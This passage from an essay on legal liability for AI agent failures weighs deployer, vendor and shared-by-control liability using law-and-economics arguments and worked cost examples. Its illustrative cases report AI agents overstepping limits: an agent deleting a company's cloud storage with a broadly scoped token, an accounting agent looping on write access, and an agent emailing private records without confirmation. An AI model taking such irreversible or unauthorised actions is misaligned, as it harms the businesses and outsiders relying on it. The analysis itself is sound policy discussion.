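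Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". The term implies that the company that built the AI should have taken on the AI's share of the blame, which supporters of deployer liability dispute. The participants also worked alone from short written scenarios, without lawyers or other jurors. The result still suggests that when a court rules out blaming the AI, the blame does not automatically pass to the company that built it.

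### The case for the vendor

The economic argument for vendor liability depends on who could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article, explain Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider". If any one of several people could have prevented an accident alone, the court should place the loss on the one who could have done so at the lowest cost. That person may be the one who caused the harm, the victim or a third party.

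Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, a Spanish translation of their article on strict liability, make the test easier for a court to apply. The court decides only which party was in the best position to weigh a precaution's cost against the harm it would prevent and to act on the result, rather than weighing them itself. That party pays even if it was not careless, so it has a reason to find out which precautions are worth their cost.

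Gabison and Xian explain why this reasoning can favour vendor liability. Users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a dangerous defect, and even if they can, they may be unable to change how it works.

Scale strengthens the argument for holding the vendor responsible. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that if a $100 safety device prevents ten equal accidents, preventing each one costs $10. Suppose a vendor with 1,000 customers can build a reliable approval step for irreversible commands for $500,000, or $500 per customer, while each customer would have to spend $2,000 to build its own. The vendor may also notice patterns that its customers miss. If agents at 30 companies try to delete storage after a login error, each company may think its case is isolated.

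Advertised safeguards strengthen the case for holding the vendor responsible, because a deployer that believes a product blocks destructive commands has less reason to block them itself.

Other writers reach a similar conclusion from the vendor's role in designing the agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat an agent's built-in goals, predictive abilities and safety features as evidence of the developer's choices, so a court could examine those choices without deciding what the agent was "thinking". Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn that the more people treat software as an independent agent, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites scholars who would apply product liability to defective designs, or make developers give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense. Either remedy would give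 developers a financial reason to build safer products.

Holding vendors responsible is difficult because they can't see all the access their customers grant. Gabison and Xian acknowledge that providers cannot anticipate every use of their agents and may not want to accept a risk they can't measure. But a vendor can foresee that some customers will leave an access token with broad permissions in a project folder, even if it can't tell which ones. It could therefore be responsible for safe defaults, such as keeping the agent out of files unrelated to its task. A customer who turned that restriction off would have a much weaker claim against the vendor.

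Full compensation from the vendor could also make customers less careful. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that victims who are always fully compensated have no financial reason to take precautions. A company in PocketOS's position could then save money by not keeping its own backups. One solution is to hold the vendor strictly liable but let it pay less or nothing if the customer failed to take reasonable care.

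Strict liability would probably raise prices too. Suppose a vendor's 1,000 customers face an average 1% chance each year of a $200,000 loss. To cover these losses, the vendor would need about $2,000 more a year from each customer, plus administrative costs. The customers already bear that risk, so most of the increase would be a regular payment in place of an unpredictable loss.

The larger problem is that careful customers would subsidise careless ones. If 900 careful customers each have a 0.5% chance of the loss and 100 careless ones each have a 5.5% chance, the average is still 1%. Every customer would pay $2,000, although the expected loss is $1,000 for a careful customer and $11,000 for a careless one.

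A vendor could charge more for risky settings or remove them, which would frustrate customers with good reasons to give an agent wide access. Kolt similarly warns that if the law held agents built for specialised fields to a higher standard, large developers might avoid those fields and leave them to smaller companies that make less safe products.

### The case for sharing responsibility by control

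A runaway often depends on decisions by several companies, each of which could have prevented it or limited the damage. Kolt therefore suggests allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence would include who had seen the results of safety tests and who could change the agent's design or operation. Kolt cites Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control.

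In an example from Brinsa, an employee asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends private information to the wrong person, the employee's request is only a small part of the explanation. The disclosure also depends on the access the employer granted and the confirmation step the developer left out.

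Under this approach, the model provider is responsible for dangerous tendencies that better training could have reduced. The provider can have a large influence, since some models overreach far less often than others in tests. The vendor is responsible for the agent's loop, its default permissions and the checks the vendor advertises. The deployer is responsible for the task, the credentials, the spending limits and its own backups. The platform operator is responsible for the types of token it offers and for how easily a command can cause permanent damage.

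The test has to include control that a company could have exercised but chose not to. Otherwise, according to a passage Kolt quotes, operators could escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". *Operational Agency* would also judge users by what they knew or could have known about the agent. A clear warning from the vendor would then increase the deployer's share of responsibility, but a test result that the vendor kept secret would not.

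The shares also have to depend on what each company did. Suppose a deployer can spend $3,000 a year on separate backups that reduce the expected loss by $5,000. The backups are worth buying if the deployer bears the whole loss, but under a rule that always splits losses equally, it saves only $2,500 and may not buy them. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that any fixed split weakens both sides' incentives like this. A rule that increased the deployer's share when it had no backups would avoid the problem, but a court would need to examine each company's conduct, which takes time and money.

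Dividing responsibility can also leave nobody fully answerable, because the vendor can blame the model, the model provider can blame the customer's settings, and the customer can blame the platform. Kolt calls this the "many hands" problem and cites research suggesting that AI companies may create it deliberately. Kolt also cites Shavit and colleagues' principle that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

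Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. The victim could collect the full compensation from any one of them, as California already generally allows. Suppose an outsider loses $2 million, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to a vendor with only $300,000 and 30% to a solvent deployer. If each owes only its own share, the outsider recovers $900,000. Under joint liability, the outsider recovers the full $2 million, but the deployer pays $1.7 million of it despite bearing only 30% of the fault.

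That is harsh on a small company that made a minor mistake. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could burden small and medium-sized AI businesses and slow innovation, but they think stronger incentives for safety justify these drawbacks. Jurors might also find fault where there is none so that a rich defendant has to pay. The experiment found little sign of this. After participants learned about rules with a sharp threshold for payment, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it.

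Joint liability is less useful to a deployer claiming for its own loss, because a court can still reduce its compensation if it was careless. Gabison and Xian would let providers and users divide the risk by contract once lawmakers and courts have clarified who bears it by default. This could work between two large companies, but a small customer may have to accept the vendor's terms, and an outsider has no contract with the vendor or the deployer.

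### The three positions applied to three cases

The table shows which company would be responsible for the PocketOS deletion, the looping accounting agent and the Copilot email fault under each of the three positions, leaving aside existing law and contracts.

| Position | PocketOS | Accounting agent | Copilot email fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | PocketOS, which chose the agent and left the token within its reach | The company that gave the agent write access and no effective limit | The customer, at least towards outsiders |
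| Vendor | Cursor, which built the agent and advertised guardrails | Whoever built the agent without a stopping point | Microsoft |
| Shared by control | Railway and PocketOS, with shares for Cursor and Anthropic depending on what they could have prevented | Whoever could have set the limit and the permissions | Microsoft |

In the PocketOS case, considering only the deployer and the vendor leaves out Railway, which probably had the easiest remedy. It only had to extend its dashboard's deletion delay to the API, which it did within days of the incident. It also knew better than its customer what the token could do. Abdelwahab writes that agents are stretching the assumptions behind Railway's API and that people with a much wider range of experience now use the platform. This supports making Railway responsible for safe defaults, although scripts had long relied on immediate deletion.

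PocketOS would still bear part of the loss under the shared approach, because a recent backup under its own control would have shortened the outage. Cursor's share depends on whether its guardrails were on and should have caught the command, which is not publicly known. Anthropic could have trained the model to stop and ask more often, but it could not see the token or the missing backup. Making Anthropic pay most of the loss is therefore hard to justify unless it knew of a serious tendency in the model and failed to disclose or reduce it.

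If the financial company built the accounting agent itself, it would be responsible under all three positions, because it was both deployer and vendor. If it bought the agent, a supporter of deployer liability would still hold the company responsible, while a supporter of vendor liability would hold the vendor responsible. Under the shared approach, the company would pay if it had ignored an available spending limit, but the vendor would pay much more if it had offered no way to set one. The company would also be responsible for the disrupted transactions if it had granted write access that the task did not need.

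The businesses that charged for the agent's requests would bear little or no responsibility unless they had promised to enforce a limit. They might have noticed the unusual volume from one customer, but heavy use can be legitimate, and they had no way to know that the agent kept working on the same faulty record.

Deployer liability is hardest to defend in the case of the Copilot fault. Only Microsoft could repair the software, so Microsoft would bear the loss under either vendor or shared liability. Because this was an ordinary software fault, there is also no reason to hold a separate model provider liable.

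A defender of deployer liability could reply that the bank should compensate the client first and then recover the money from Microsoft, because the client entrusts confidential email to the bank and has no relationship with Microsoft. This is a reasonable way to protect outsiders, but it leaves the bank with the loss if a liability cap blocks recovery. Dalley's principle would not clearly justify that result, since it covers only foreseeable consequences and the bank had no particular reason to expect this fault.

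### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of these disagreements depend on facts. Cursor's records could show whether its guardrails should have blocked the deletion, and a vendor's incident reports could show whether it had seen the same failure before. *Operational Agency* would treat a developer as knowing about any risk recorded in its own system's logs, so a court would need those logs. Evidence that a vendor could add a reliable approval step for a few dollars per customer would greatly weaken the argument that strict liability would make agents unaffordable.

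Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they could still disagree about who should pay for accidents that would cost more to prevent than the harm they cause. Calabresi and Hirschoff compare two rules that would, under ideal conditions, prevent the same accidents. One leaves the cost of the remaining accidents with the victims, while the other places it on those who caused them. The two rules are equally efficient under those conditions, so the choice depends on who people think should bear that cost.

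Kolt's two criteria can conflict in the same way. A small deployer may have been able to prevent a loss but lack the money to cover it, while a wealthy model provider could pay but had little chance of preventing it. People who put compensating the victim first will accept a larger payment from the provider, but those who think a company should pay only for its own failures will reject it, even if the victim then receives less.
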